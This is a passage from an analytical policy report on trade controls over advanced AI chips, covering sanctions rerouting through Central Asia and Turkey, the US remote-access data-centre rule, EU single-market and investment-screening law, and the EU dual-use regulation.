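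The import-to-export ratio for sanctioned goods fell by about 60 percentage points more in the three customs union members than elsewhere. In neutral countries bordering the union, the extra drop was roughly a tenth as large. The economists think this is probably because goods bound for those countries create a record when they leave the union, so customs officials can notice if a shipment is missing. A lorry going from Russia to Kazakhstan stays inside the union, so it creates no such record.

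The 2025 edition of *The Eurasian Roundabout*, the most recent version, estimates that goods sold on through the three countries and goods lost in transit together offset less than 10 percent of the sanctions' impact. Direct sales from China, Turkey and other neutral countries mattered more. The effect varied widely by product, however. For more than 450 product groups, extra exports to the three countries made up for over half of the lost direct sales. For laptops, the closest of the published examples to an AI server, the extra exports exceeded the lost direct sales.

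Official trade statistics miss outright smuggling, and many product groups mix sanctioned and permitted goods. Brookings' *Transshipments from the EU to Russia*, a later analysis using international trade data, calls the evidence "circumstantial" but finds that the surge in exports is too large for local demand to explain.

The countries that the goods passed through, at least on paper, also benefited from the trade. In 2022, the extra trade from Western economies equalled 8 to 11 percent of GDP in Kyrgyzstan and Armenia. A government with that much at stake is unlikely to tighten its checks without outside pressure.

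### How the EU responded

The EU began by restricting the transit of dual-use goods through Russia in February 2023, and in June it added goods that strengthen Russian industry. This is the only measure with a usable estimate of its effect. Chupilkin and colleagues found that losses of dual-use goods in transit fell in 2023 relative to the trend for unsanctioned goods, but losses of industrial and luxury goods did not. The ban made the practice harder but did not end it. Banks probably helped too. Rerouting was much weaker for products that exporters usually sell with a letter of credit, which requires the banks on both sides to check the customers.

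The next measure was a contract clause. Since March 2024, EU exporters of certain sensitive goods have had to forbid re-export to Russia in their contracts with buyers outside a short list of partner countries. Honest buyers will respect the clause, and exporters gain a legal claim against dishonest ones, but damages would be hard to win from a shell company in Bishkek. The economists' data end before the clause took effect, so they don't measure its effect. The clause evidently did not close the route, since flows of some high-priority goods from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan to Russia increased in 2025, according to a report cited in The Caspian Post's *The Central Asian Corridor Powering Russia's Wartime Trade*.

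In June 2023 the EU created an "anti-circumvention tool" that lets it ban exports of particular goods to an entire non-EU country. It first used the tool almost three years later. By then EU shipments of dual-use goods to Kyrgyzstan had risen by about 800 percent since 2022, and Kyrgyz re-exports of such goods to Russia by about 1,200 percent, according to Commission figures in Particle.news' *EU Uses First Country-Level Sanctions Tool to Curb Kyrgyz Re-Exports to Russia*.

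Fergana's *EU Hits Kyrgyzstan With First-Ever Anti-Circumvention Sanctions in 20th Russia Package* reports that Hungary and Slovakia held up the EU's 20th Russia sanctions package from February 2026 until April. The EU then banned exports to Kyrgyzstan under two product codes. According to Interfax's *EU activates anti-circumvention tool for first time* (2026), these cover computer-controlled metalworking machines and equipment for transmitting data, including switches and routers. AI clusters need switches to connect their servers, but the servers come under a different code.

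The law firm Ropes & Gray notes in *The EU's 20th Sanctions Package Against Russia* that the tool assesses the risk of diversion by destination country instead of by the companies in a transaction. The EU thus restricted one member of the Eurasian Economic Union's customs union but not the others, as the AI Diffusion Rule would have done within the EU. The model predicts that some of the trade will move to Kazakhstan or Armenia, as long as moving it costs less than the new obstacle. bne IntelliNews' *EU imposes “anti-circumvention” sanctions on Kyrgyzstan for assisting Russia* called it an open question whether the ban would stop the traders or push them to new methods, and the months since April may be too few to tell.

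In July the EU returned to sanctioning individual companies, listing two firms from Kazakhstan, three from Kyrgyzstan and a Kyrgyz bank (Ismailov, 2026, *EU Sanctions Kazakhstan Kyrgyzstan Firms in Latest Russia Package*). This approach avoids punishing a whole country, but traders can register new companies faster than the EU's 27 governments can agree to list them.

### Turkey shares the tariff but not the sanctions

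Turkey has been in a customs union with the EU since 1996. The union covers industrial goods, so a German manufacturer can sell a server to a Turkish buyer duty-free. Turkey also applies the EU's external tariff to most goods from elsewhere. It has not joined the EU's sanctions on Russia.

The border between the EU and Turkey still has customs posts, and a server that leaves Bulgaria for Istanbul needs an export declaration. Once it has left, EU governments depend on Turkish law and the contract with the buyer to control where it goes next. The common tariff does not align the two partners' export controls.

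Turkish exports to Russia dipped in March and April 2022 and then rose well above their pre-war level. Chupilkin and colleagues found larger increases for dual-use and industrial goods under sanctions than for other goods, and average prices about 20 percent higher than they would otherwise have expected. Some of the growth came from Turkish industry taking over customers that European firms had left, and some may have been European goods passing through Turkey. JAMnews' *Chip up the sleeve* reports that Turkey's imports of European and American goods grew by $55.5 billion in the first two years of the war. Because Turkey is a large economy with many uses for these goods, that increase is much weaker evidence of diversion than a similar jump in Kyrgyzstan would be.

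The EU has banned machine tool exports to all of Kyrgyzstan, but in Turkey it has only listed individual companies. This may be partly because less trade is at stake with Kyrgyzstan, so the ban costs European manufacturers very little.

A chip-control agreement with a bloc can include governments that set their own export policies. For example, a deal that treats "the EU and its customs union" as one territory would include Turkey, which has kept its own policy on what may go to Russia.

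### What is known about smuggled AI chips

Estimates of the number of AI chips smuggled into China are rough. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated the 2024 total at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. At eight chips per server, the median is 17,500 servers and the low end is 1,250. With a range this wide, BIS has little basis for judging whether a new rule has worked.

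The best-known prosecution began in Singapore in February 2025, when the authorities charged three men with fraud under Singapore's law, not with breaching American export rules. Prosecutors alleged that the men had deceived server suppliers about who would use the equipment. The case involved about $390 million. Singapore's law minister said that Dell and Super Micro had supplied the servers to companies in Singapore, which then sent them to Malaysia, and that the government did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination.

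The servers crossed a border with customs officers on both sides, but customs checks evidently give little protection if nobody has told the officers to ask about American licences. The crossing still creates a record, so an investigator can at least find out that the servers left.

The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed International, a data centre company based in Singapore, had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's technology and that the US Commerce Department was examining whether it had helped Chinese companies get round the export controls. Nvidia said it had found no sign of diversion. More than a year later the investigation remains controversial, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026). If the chips are still in their data centres, what matters is who uses them and who is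 behind the company, and no customs record could show either.

BIS did not name Megaspeed as a reason for its November list of five countries. As Bureaucracy Times points out, BIS also did not break down the evidence for diversion by country, so outsiders cannot compare Singapore's record with, say, the Netherlands'.

In the prominent public cases, chips passed through South-East Asia, not the EU. This could be because few chips leak from Europe, because American investigators have looked harder elsewhere, or because a union without internal customs records produces fewer leads.

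### Šefčovič's "no leakage"

On November 30, 2026, Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said that the EU and its members had effective export controls and that there was "no leakage". He was objecting to the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress that would extend American controls on chipmaking equipment to European companies, above all the Dutch manufacturer ASML (Euronews, *EU tells Washington not to impose its China chip restrictions on Europe*, 2026; Xinhua, *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill*, 2026).

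The statement is believable for ASML's most advanced machines. There are few of them, each is enormous, and ASML's engineers install and service them, so it is unlikely that anyone could move one to a second member state and send it on from there unnoticed.

The claim is much harder to defend as a general description of European export controls. The European Court of Auditors had published its findings on forum-shopping 20 days earlier. Those findings concern sanctions on Russia, and a customs office that is careless about machine parts for Russia might be stricter about AI servers for China. But the same officers check both kinds of goods at the same border points. The Court also found that the Commission's monitoring of the sanctions focuses on the Russian economy and on trade flows rather than on what happens inside the EU. If the Commission monitors chips the same way, it could not know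 which member states, if any, are letting controlled chips out.

### How AI servers differ from engine parts

The method that exposed the Eurasian routes would not reveal diverted AI servers. The $2 billion of goods that went missing each year would equal about 6,700 servers at an assumed price of $300,000 each. That sum stands out in Kyrgyzstan's trade figures but would be hard to see in Germany's, especially because customs codes group AI servers with other computers.

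An investigator can identify an individual server, which is rarely possible with a box of engine parts, because each server has a serial number and the manufacturer knows its first buyer. AI servers also have far fewer buyers than laptops, so a supplier can be expected to know most of them. These advantages disappear if the server passes through several resellers or if nobody checks on it after delivery. According to prosecutors in Singapore, suppliers knew exactly what they had sold but had been lied to about where it was going.

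Freight also matters less. Moving a tractor from Germany to Kazakhstan costs a noticeable part of its price, whereas an AI server is worth so much for its weight that a smuggler can fly it almost anywhere. In the model, the cost of moving the goods is close to zero with or without a customs union, but a union removes a chance of detection. A smuggler in Frankfurt can therefore consider sending servers to Kuala Lumpur as readily as to Warsaw or Milan, and better checks at every EU exit would leave the weak spots elsewhere in the world.

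Penalties vary more between buyers. The threat of losing its chip supply can deter an established cloud company even if the chance of detection is low, but a shell company set up for a single order has no future supply to lose. The final user in China can also leave the servers where they are and rent them, an option that a Russian factory in need of engine parts never had.

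## Cloud access and company ownership

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could generally rent AI chips in Frankfurt or Johor without an American licence, because BIS had decided in 2009 that supplying computing power is not an export. The control BIS has now introduced depends on who owns the customer, and hardly at all on where the customer or the chips are. It therefore treats EU members alike, but it distinguishes between companies by their ownership, which EU law mostly ignores.

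### Why renting was not an export

In October 2008, an unnamed company asked BIS whether export regulations applied to cloud computing, which was then new. The company explained that its customers ran programs on shared machines and that it could not see what the programs did. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) replied that the regulations do not cover the service, because a provider of computing power does not send the customer any goods, software or technology and so is not exporting anything. Providers therefore did not have to ask about their customers' nationality.

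A provider that sent customers controlled software, or unpublished manuals for using the system, would still be exporting those items. Americans also still needed a licence for any service they knew would directly help someone build chemical or biological weapons, or missiles in certain countries.

BIS also stopped applying an existing limit on remote use to cloud systems. One of its licence exemptions for powerful computers barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using the machines, in person or over a network. The company pointed out that a cloud sends each job to whichever machines are free, so nobody can tell which customer is on which machine. BIS agreed that this made the limit impractical.

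In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), BIS extended the reasoning to software. A foreign user of a program on an American server sends data and gets results back, but never receives the program. BIS therefore saw no export of software, even if the user was a foreign government that would have needed a licence to download it. DeButts (2014), a lawyer, thought that this opinion, together with the earlier opinions, fully explained how cloud companies could lawfully serve customers abroad without export authorisation. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) had been less satisfied with the early opinions, because they covered few situations and left the burden of compliance on the customer instead of the provider.

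Neither opinion was about renting AI chips to Chinese companies, and BIS warned in 2009 that different facts might lead to different obligations. In May 2025 it told suppliers that they might need a licence if they knew a cloud company would train AI models for Chinese military or weapons purposes. Ordinary commercial renting remained outside the controls.

### How the new control reaches a rented chip

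The Export Control Reform Act covers exports, re-exports and in-country transfers but does not explicitly address remote access (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). BIS worked around this by putting a condition on the hardware instead of regulating the rental contract.

Under the new section 744.24 of the regulations, anyone who ships or transfers a controlled chip needs a licence if they know it will go into any data centre outside the United States that supplies a significant volume of computing to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications case by case.

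BIS has long defined "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, so a supplier cannot avoid the requirement by declining to draw an obvious conclusion. BIS also expects data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control.

Suppose the Frankfurt cloud company buys chips in March for German customers and signs up a Chinese-owned customer in June. Its distributor did nothing wrong if it had no reason to expect this. But the change of end use counts as an in-country transfer, so the cloud company needs a licence before it starts serving the new customer, even though the chips haven't moved. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement applies whether or not the current holder took part in the original sale, so buying the servers second-hand doesn't avoid it. Building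 American chips into a European server doesn't avoid it either, because the usual allowance for small shares of American content does not apply.

### What 12 million TPP amounts to

The volume of computing becomes significant above 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H100s, or 95 of the Frankfurt company's servers. A full rack of Rubin chips has about 10.1 million TPP, so a provider could rent one Rubin rack to a Chinese company without a licence but would need a licence to rent it two.

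With 12 million TPP, a customer can in theory do about 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If it achieves 40 percent of that in practice, it can repeat the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in about 12 days. It would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted renting for training. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would halve both times. The threshold is therefore far below what a company needs to train a leading model, but enough for useful research or for running a finished model for many users.

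The limit applies to the computing that restricted companies can use, so a provider with a much larger data centre can still serve them up to that amount. It is harder to measure how much they can use. If a Chinese-owned customer pays for 500 H100s but the provider's software can send its jobs to any of 5,000, it is unclear whether 500 or 5,000 counts toward the limit. Much the same problem led BIS to abandon its earlier limit in 2009. Morrison Foerster suggests that providers consider keeping separate chips for such customers, and that they comment on the threshold and how computing is counted toward it.

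The 12 million limit also covers "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If the Frankfurt company runs 400 H100s in Frankfurt and 400 in Warsaw as one system, a Chinese-owned customer that can use all 800 is over the limit. Unlike the rules on shipments, this limit doesn't depend on whether the chips are in the same country.

However, the limit applies to each data centre or linked group, so a customer can get around it by renting from several unrelated providers. Ten providers could each supply 700 H100s (about 11.1 million TPP) without a licence. Training one model across ten separate clouds would be slow and awkward, but a company running a finished model for its users could split the work easily. This is simpler in the EU, where a customer can choose providers in any of the 27 member states without setting up a company in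 each.

### Existing customers and recommender systems

Data centres that supplied such customers before the rule was published on November 19 have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". Applying by the deadline is not enough, so data centres depend on BIS deciding in time. Comments on the rule close on January 19, which leaves BIS only four weeks to reconsider the threshold before the deadline.

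BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products a shop displays or the videos a social network plays next. It reasoned that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption matters a great deal to a company such as ByteDance, which needs many chips for TikTok's video feed but also develops large language models. A data centre can rent ByteDance chips for the feed without a licence, but it needs one to exceed the threshold when the chips are for language models.

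The same chips can do both jobs, and a customer can switch from one to the other in an afternoon. The provider may have to rely on a promise in the contract unless it monitors the customer's workloads closely enough to tell which job the chips are doing. Many customers would resist such monitoring because their programs and data are trade secrets.

### A company's headquarters instead of its location

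BIS has applied a headquarters test to shipments since October 2023. The new rule extends the test to computing. The table assumes that each customer uses more than 12 million TPP in Frankfurt and that no exemption or other control applies.

| Customer | Licence under section 744.24 |
|---|---|
| Singapore company with Singaporean owners | No |
| Singapore company with a parent in Shenzhen | Yes |
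| German company whose own staff log in from Shanghai | No |
| German carmaker's subsidiary with its headquarters in Shanghai | Yes |
| Singapore reseller supplying a company in Shenzhen | Yes, if the provider knows |

The third row is perhaps the most surprising, because the person using the chips is in China. The fourth has the opposite result. The ultimate parent is German, but the subsidiary is headquartered in China, and either a headquarters or an ultimate parent there is enough for the control to apply. The last row follows from the words "direct or indirect", which BIS included so that a middleman would not break the connection.

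This departure from control by place is easy to miss. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) described the new restrictions as applying to data centres in embargoed countries, but their main purpose is to cover data centres everywhere else.

A headquarters test suits remote access because the customer's location is easy to disguise and has little to do with who benefits. It also puts a provider in Warsaw under the same rule as one in Frankfurt. But a company can move its headquarters more easily than a factory, and it is unclear how the test applies to a joint venture in which a Chinese group holds 49 percent. BIS expects providers to look into ownership and control generally, but the licence requirement depends on a narrower test, so a provider could find a large Chinese minority stake and still not know whether it needed to apply for a licence.

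Press reports differ on the nationality of Megaspeed, the data centre company under investigation by US officials. On the same day in November, Johnson called it a Chinese company, while Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, called it a Singapore company. A supplier has to decide which description is right before shipping anything to it.

### Objections to the rule

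Some of the criticism concerns procedure. BIS relied on the 2018 Act to issue the rule without first asking for comments. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan quoted a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. The case for speed is reasonable, since a long consultation would have given providers time to buy chips and sign Chinese customers before the rule took effect. But it is weaker for details such as the definition of linked data centres, which engineers could have helped BIS with.

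The law firm Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier data centre deployments for Chinese companies "contestable". A provider that relied on BIS's 2009 opinion can argue that BIS told the industry that computing power was not an export and that nobody needed to ask a customer's nationality. BIS can answer that the opinion never covered the hardware, and that it has required a licence since 2023 for chips destined for companies with a Chinese parent. That answer is stronger where a data centre bought the chips for one Chinese customer than where it rented out spare capacity to many customers.

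The company that wrote to BIS in 2008 could not see what its customers were running, and many providers still can't. However, the threshold limits the burden on providers because most customers fall below it. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, 760 H100s cost about $13 million a year. A provider negotiating a contract of that size can ask who owns the customer and will probably want to know anyway, if only to be sure of payment. A provider with many small Chinese-owned customers would have much more work if BIS adds their use together.

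Another objection is that Chinese customers will switch to providers with Chinese chips, which would earn the revenue that American and European companies lose. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an endorsement of the bill now before Congress, gives the main counterargument, which is that without a control on remote access, adversaries can use the same chips they are barred from acquiring physically. Which argument matters more depends on how good and plentiful Chinese chips are. If Chinese companies could easily get equivalent chips at home, they would have less reason to rent American ones in Malaysia.

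### The Remote Access Security Act

The version of the *Remote Access Security Act* that the US House of Representatives passed in January 2026 would give BIS the explicit power it lacks to regulate remote access, alongside exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location, where the Commerce Secretary finds that the use could pose a serious risk to US national security or foreign policy.

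This is broader than the November rule in at least two ways. It could apply to any item under US jurisdiction, including software, and it could cover data centres in the United States. An American company that buys chips for a data centre in Virginia makes no export, re-export or in-country transfer, because all three involve a foreign country, so Section 744.24 does not appear to stop it from renting the chips to a customer in Shenzhen. The law firm Wiley likewise concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the rule narrows the old exemption for cloud services but does not entirely overturn it.

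Critics of the rule can also use the bill to argue that BIS lacks the power to control remote access, since it is otherwise unclear why Congress would need to add it. BIS's best reply is that the rule controls what people do with hardware, and the 2018 Act already allows such controls. A court challenge would be difficult in any case, because the Act exempts most BIS decisions from the usual law on judicial review of agencies.

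Representative Mike Lawler brought the bill to the House floor under an expedited procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Lobby's legislative tracker, *Remote Access Security Act*, shows that the House passed it by 369 votes to 22. The Senate then sent it to its banking committee, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed it there in August. If the Senate does not act before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, the bill lapses and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

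Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a separate version in December 2025. It is closer to BIS's headquarters test but also covers companies located in a country of concern, whoever owns them. A German carmaker's office in Shanghai might then count as Chinese even if the carmaker has no headquarters in China.

### Renting across the single market

The EU treaty bars member states from restricting services that a company in one member state provides to customers in another. A 2018 EU regulation also bars governments from requiring that non-personal data stay within their borders, except for reasons of public security. A provider with one data centre near Zaragoza can therefore serve customers in all 27 member states and move their data freely to and from Spain.

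Restricting rentals by country would be almost useless in these conditions. A test based on where the customer's parent company is headquartered still works, because an Irish customer with a Chinese parent faces the same American requirement in every member state.

EU law takes the opposite approach to ownership. Under Article 54 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), members must treat a company like one of their own nationals if it was formed under a member's law and has its registered office, central administration or principal place of business in the EU. Another article extends this to services. An Irish subsidiary of a Shenzhen group is therefore an Irish company, with the same right as any other to open a branch in Spain or rent chips there.

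ASEAN's 1995 services agreement is stricter. Members may deny its benefits to a company that outsiders own or control and that does no substantive business in the region. A Chinese group with only a shell company in Singapore therefore cannot count on the agreement to rent chips in Malaysia, but one with a real business in Singapore probably can.

### An Irish customer with a Chinese parent

Suppose the Shenzhen group's Irish subsidiary wants to rent 1,000 H100s from a Spanish-owned provider near Zaragoza. The chips total about 15.8 million TPP, so the provider needs an American licence first. The case is plausible, since TikTok runs much of its European business through an Irish company and uses data centres in several countries.

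| Transaction | US law | EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Irish subsidiary rents 1,000 H100s for a language model | Provider needs a licence | Spain cannot object to the Chinese parent without a public-security case |
| It rents 700 | No licence | Same |
| It rents 1,000 for a shop's recommender system | Exempt | Same |
| It buys 1,000 and installs them in Spain | Licence for the shipment | Same |
| The Shenzhen group buys the Spanish provider | Licence for new chips; for existing chips, depends on their use | Spain can screen the purchase |

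If the provider goes ahead without a licence, it breaks US law and may lose its supply of chips, but the Spanish authorities have no duty to punish it. The EU's dual-use rules do not help them, because no chips leave the EU. Spain could write its own law against such rentals, but it would have to show that there is a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society and that the restriction is no wider than necessary. American intelligence about what the customer was doing might be enough to show such a threat, but the American government's view of the customer would not be.

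The provider has more freedom than the Spanish government, and can turn the customer down to avoid risking its chip supply. The EU's "blocking statute" forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, but it does not cover the chip controls. Another EU regulation stops cloud sellers from using their general terms to refuse business customers because they are established in another member state. Refusing a customer because its parent company is in Shenzhen is different, so it is probably lawful.

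In practice, a private company can enforce the American rule where its government could not easily impose a similar one. The provider can usually find out who owns a customer, because an ordinary Irish subsidiary has to name its parent in its accounts. A chain of shell companies is harder to trace. Registers of companies' ultimate owners have been less useful for this since 2022, when the EU's Court of Justice struck down general public access to them.

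### Buying the data centre

Foreign companies can get access to chips through investment as well as through trade in goods and services. If the Shenzhen group buys the Spanish provider, it acquires the chips, staff and customer contracts without moving a server. The treaty also protects such purchases, because the free movement of capital extends to investors from outside the EU, though governments can restrict them more than investors from inside it.

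Chinese investors have already bought European data centres. In 2016 a Chinese consortium acquired 49 percent of Global Switch, a London company with sites in Amsterdam, Frankfurt, Madrid and Paris, and Chinese investors later took a majority. Global Switch mainly rents out space and power to customers who bring their own servers, so owning the building does not mean owning the chips. A German bank with servers there does not count as a Chinese company under the headquarters test. A cautious chip supplier would still want to know that the landlord has physical access to the servers.

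The EU's main safeguard is investment screening, in which a government reviews a foreign purchase and can block it or attach conditions. A 2019 regulation lets member states consider the effects on areas including AI, semiconductors, and data processing and storage. It requires them to exchange information and allows the Commission to give an opinion. But it did not require any member state to have a screening law, and only about half had one when the EU adopted the regulation.

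Article 54 also weakens the 2019 regulation, which covers investors from outside the EU but generally not an EU company that they own. The Court of Justice confirmed this in 2023 in *Xella*, after Hungary had blocked a Hungarian company with a parent in Bermuda from buying a gravel quarry. The Court held that the buyer was an EU company with freedom of establishment, and that the local supply of gravel was not a sufficiently serious matter of public security. A government would have a better argument for blocking the purchase of a data centre with thousands of AI chips, but it would still have to make that argument if the buyer were the Irish subsidiary.

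In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member governments agreed on a replacement that requires every member to screen investments in a common minimum set of sensitive sectors, including AI and semiconductors. It also covers purchases by EU companies under foreign control. Members have 18 months to prepare after it enters into force, so the older system still governs purchases made now. An ordinary data centre may fall outside the minimum if it is not critical infrastructure and its owner does not develop AI.

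Under the new regulation, each member state still makes the final decision on purchases within its borders, though the Commission and other members can object. Members can also screen more sectors than the minimum, and they will probably continue to differ in how strictly they apply the common rules. A Chinese group refused in Germany could therefore try to buy a company in a member state with a more welcoming government, then serve German customers from there.

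Screening does not cover a customer that only rents chips, and national laws differ on whether it covers a new data centre that a foreign company builds for itself. The Shenzhen group might need only planning permission and a power connection to build one near Zaragoza, but it would still need a US licence for every shipment of controlled chips to the site.

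## The EU dual-use regulation: one list, national licences

Like the US, the EU controls chip exports, and since November 2025 its controls have covered processors as powerful as the H100. To sell its servers to a buyer outside the EU, the Spanish provider near Zaragoza would need a licence under EU law, and a Spanish office would decide whether to grant it.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) covers exports, brokering (arranging a sale between two countries outside the EU), technical assistance, transit through the EU and, in a few cases, transfers between member states.

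### What needs a licence

Annex I of the regulation is the common list. It contains more than 1,800 items in ten categories, according to the European Commission's latest annual report on export controls, *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). A company needs an authorisation to export any listed item from the EU, whatever the destination.

"Catch-all" controls extend the licence requirement to some items not on the list. They apply mainly when a licensing office informs an exporter that an item may contribute to weapons of mass destruction, or may have a military use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter who already knows of such a use must tell the office and wait for its decision. Member states may also require a licence when the exporter only has grounds to suspect such a use. Belgium leaves export licensing to its regions, and Flanders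 and Wallonia have both adopted this stricter rule (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026).

A catch-all could in principle stop a shipment of chips that are too slow for the list, but it works poorly for China. The EU's arms embargo on China is a political declaration from 1989, and it is disputed whether a declaration counts as an embargo under the regulation. It is also unclear whether training an AI model for an army's intelligence branch would count as military use, because the definition covers building an item into a weapon or using equipment to develop and produce weapons.

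Inside the EU, goods on the common list move freely unless they also appear in Annex IV, a short list of the most sensitive items, such as stealth technology, missile parts and certain nuclear materials. AI chips are not in Annex IV. A company that sells a listed item outside Annex IV to a customer in another member state only has to note on the commercial documents that the item is subject to control if it leaves the EU.

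A member may require a licence for other transfers only if exporting the goods directly would need an individual licence, nobody will process them before they leave the EU, and the seller or the licensing office knows that they will end up outside it. The regulation forbids checks at internal borders to enforce this, so the member has to rely on what the seller discloses.

### From Rotterdam to Budapest to Belgrade

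Suppose a company in Budapest buys a server with eight H100s from a distributor in Rotterdam, then agrees to sell it to a company in Belgrade, Serbia, which is outside the EU. Moving the server from Rotterdam to Budapest needs no EU licence, but the sale to Belgrade needs one. Because the exporter is Hungarian, Hungary's licensing office decides whether to grant it.

The Hungarian office must consider Hungary's international commitments, its foreign and security policy, any sanctions, and the likely end use, including the risk of diversion. It must also check whether another member has refused an "essentially identical" transaction, meaning one with much the same item and the same end user or consignee. If the Dutch office had refused to license such a server for the Belgrade company, the Hungarian office would have to consult the Dutch office before deciding. Hungary could still approve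 the sale, but it would have to explain its decision to the other members and the Commission. A buyer can avoid this check by ordering through a newly registered company, because no earlier refusal will match that company's name.

The server's location also affects the decision. If it is still in Rotterdam when the Hungarian company applies, the Hungarian office must consult the Dutch one, which normally has ten working days to object. A Dutch objection binds Hungary. Once the server is in Budapest, the Netherlands can only ask Hungary to refuse, on the ground that the sale might harm essential Dutch security interests.

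| Sale | Who decides | What the Netherlands can do |
|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam distributor sells directly to Belgrade | Dutch office | Decide |
| Budapest company sells to Belgrade, server still in Rotterdam | Hungarian office | Object within ten working days, which binds Hungary |
| Budapest company sells to Belgrade, server already in Budapest | Hungarian office | Ask Hungary to refuse, if it hears of the sale |
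| Budapest company sells to Zurich | No office examines the sale | Ask Hungary to intervene, if it hears of the sale |

An exporter who expects the Dutch authorities to refuse an export licence therefore has a reason to sell the server to a Hungarian company and move it to Hungary before anyone applies for one. The European Court of Auditors found similar forum-shopping at customs offices, but this kind happens earlier and can be entirely legal.

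A Hungarian licence is valid throughout the EU, so the lorry may leave through Hungary, Croatia or a Romanian port. Customs officers can hold the server if they suspect that the licensing office lacked relevant information or that circumstances have changed since it issued the licence. They must then consult the Hungarian office and release the server if it stands by its decision or fails to answer in time. The Commission has built an electronic system that passes licence details to customs offices. In 2024 Latvia, Romania, Italy, Slovenia and Wallonia used it, while Hungary had only expressed interest.

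A general authorisation called EU001 makes the sale to Zurich simpler. It lets registered exporters send most listed items to ten destinations, including Switzerland, the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan, without applying for each sale. Exporters with an internal compliance programme can also apply for a global authorisation, which covers many shipments by one exporter, often to several countries.

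The regulation also applies in Northern Ireland under the Brexit agreements, so the British licensing office decides on exports from Belfast to countries outside the EU. Servers can move from Dublin to Belfast as freely as they move between EU member states.

### Why a trade law governs security decisions

Governments control exports of dual-use goods to protect security, which is mostly a national matter in the EU. But an export ban is also a trade measure, and the EU has exclusive power over trade policy. In October 1995 the EU's Court of Justice decided two German cases about this overlap.

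In *Werner*, Germany refused a German company a licence to export an industrial furnace to Libya. In *Leifer*, German prosecutors charged several people with sending industrial plant and chemicals to Iraq in the 1980s without licences. Both cases raised the question of whether Germany could restrict such exports at all, given that trade policy belonged to what was then the European Community.

The Court held that a measure restricting exports is part of the common commercial policy, and so remains subject to EU law, even if its aims are foreign policy and security. It also held that the EU's general export rules allowed members to restrict exports for reasons of public security, including external security, so Germany could keep its controls. In *Leifer*, the Court added that members have some discretion in judging what their security requires, but national courts must check that a restriction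 is proportionate.

These judgments undermined the system the members had just set up. In 1994 they had put the procedures in a Community regulation and the list of goods in a separate decision between governments, to keep the list outside Community law. Since 2000 the list has been part of the regulation. The European Parliament and Council adopted the current version under Article 207(2) of the EU's founding treaty, the article on trade policy.

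Trade policy is an exclusive EU power, so member states can act alone only where EU law permits it. When the Netherlands adds a machine to its own control list, it uses a power that the regulation gives it. All 27 governments apply the common EU list, but each licensing decision still depends on national judgements about security. The EU treaty describes national security as the sole responsibility of each member state.

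### How Russia could block the EU's list

The Commission can update Annex I through a "delegated regulation", which takes effect unless the Council or the Parliament objects. But under the 2021 regulation, it can add only items that fall within commitments member states have accepted in the international export-control regimes or under treaties.

The relevant regime for chips is the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods. Its members include the United States, Russia and every EU state except Cyprus, but not China. Changes to the lists require consensus, so any member can block them. Russia has consistently vetoed additions since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq.

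The Arrangement must have agreed on some changes, because the EU's September 2026 update includes decisions it took in 2025. But the common list fell behind on the most contested technologies. The 2024 update added nuclear equipment, toxins, chemical precursors and noise-reduction equipment, but not advanced AI chips, which the United States had begun to control two years earlier.

The list contained older entries related to AI hardware. One covered "neural network integrated circuits" without any measure of performance. Another measured a computer's speed at 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists need for simulations, whereas AI systems mostly use 16 bits or fewer. A server could therefore be excellent for AI but still score low.

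### The formula that left out ASML's machines

The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto silicon. Its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines were already on the common list because of the short wavelength of their light. Its immersion machines, which are one generation older but can still make advanced chips, were not. The list tests them by the smallest feature they can print:

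smallest feature = wavelength × K ÷ numerical aperture

A machine needs a licence if the wavelength of its light, multiplied by a constant K and divided by the numerical aperture of its lens, is 45 nanometres or less. The list fixes K, and the numerical aperture describes how much light the lens gathers. ASML's immersion machines use light of 193 nanometres and have a numerical aperture of 1.35. With K at 0.35, as in the Wassenaar entry, the result is 50 nanometres, so the machines fell just above the threshold and did not need a licence under this rule.

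In September 2023 the Netherlands, acting alone, began requiring ASML to get a Dutch licence to export its more advanced immersion machines from the EU. A year later it extended the requirement to two older models, which the United States had been controlling under its own rules.

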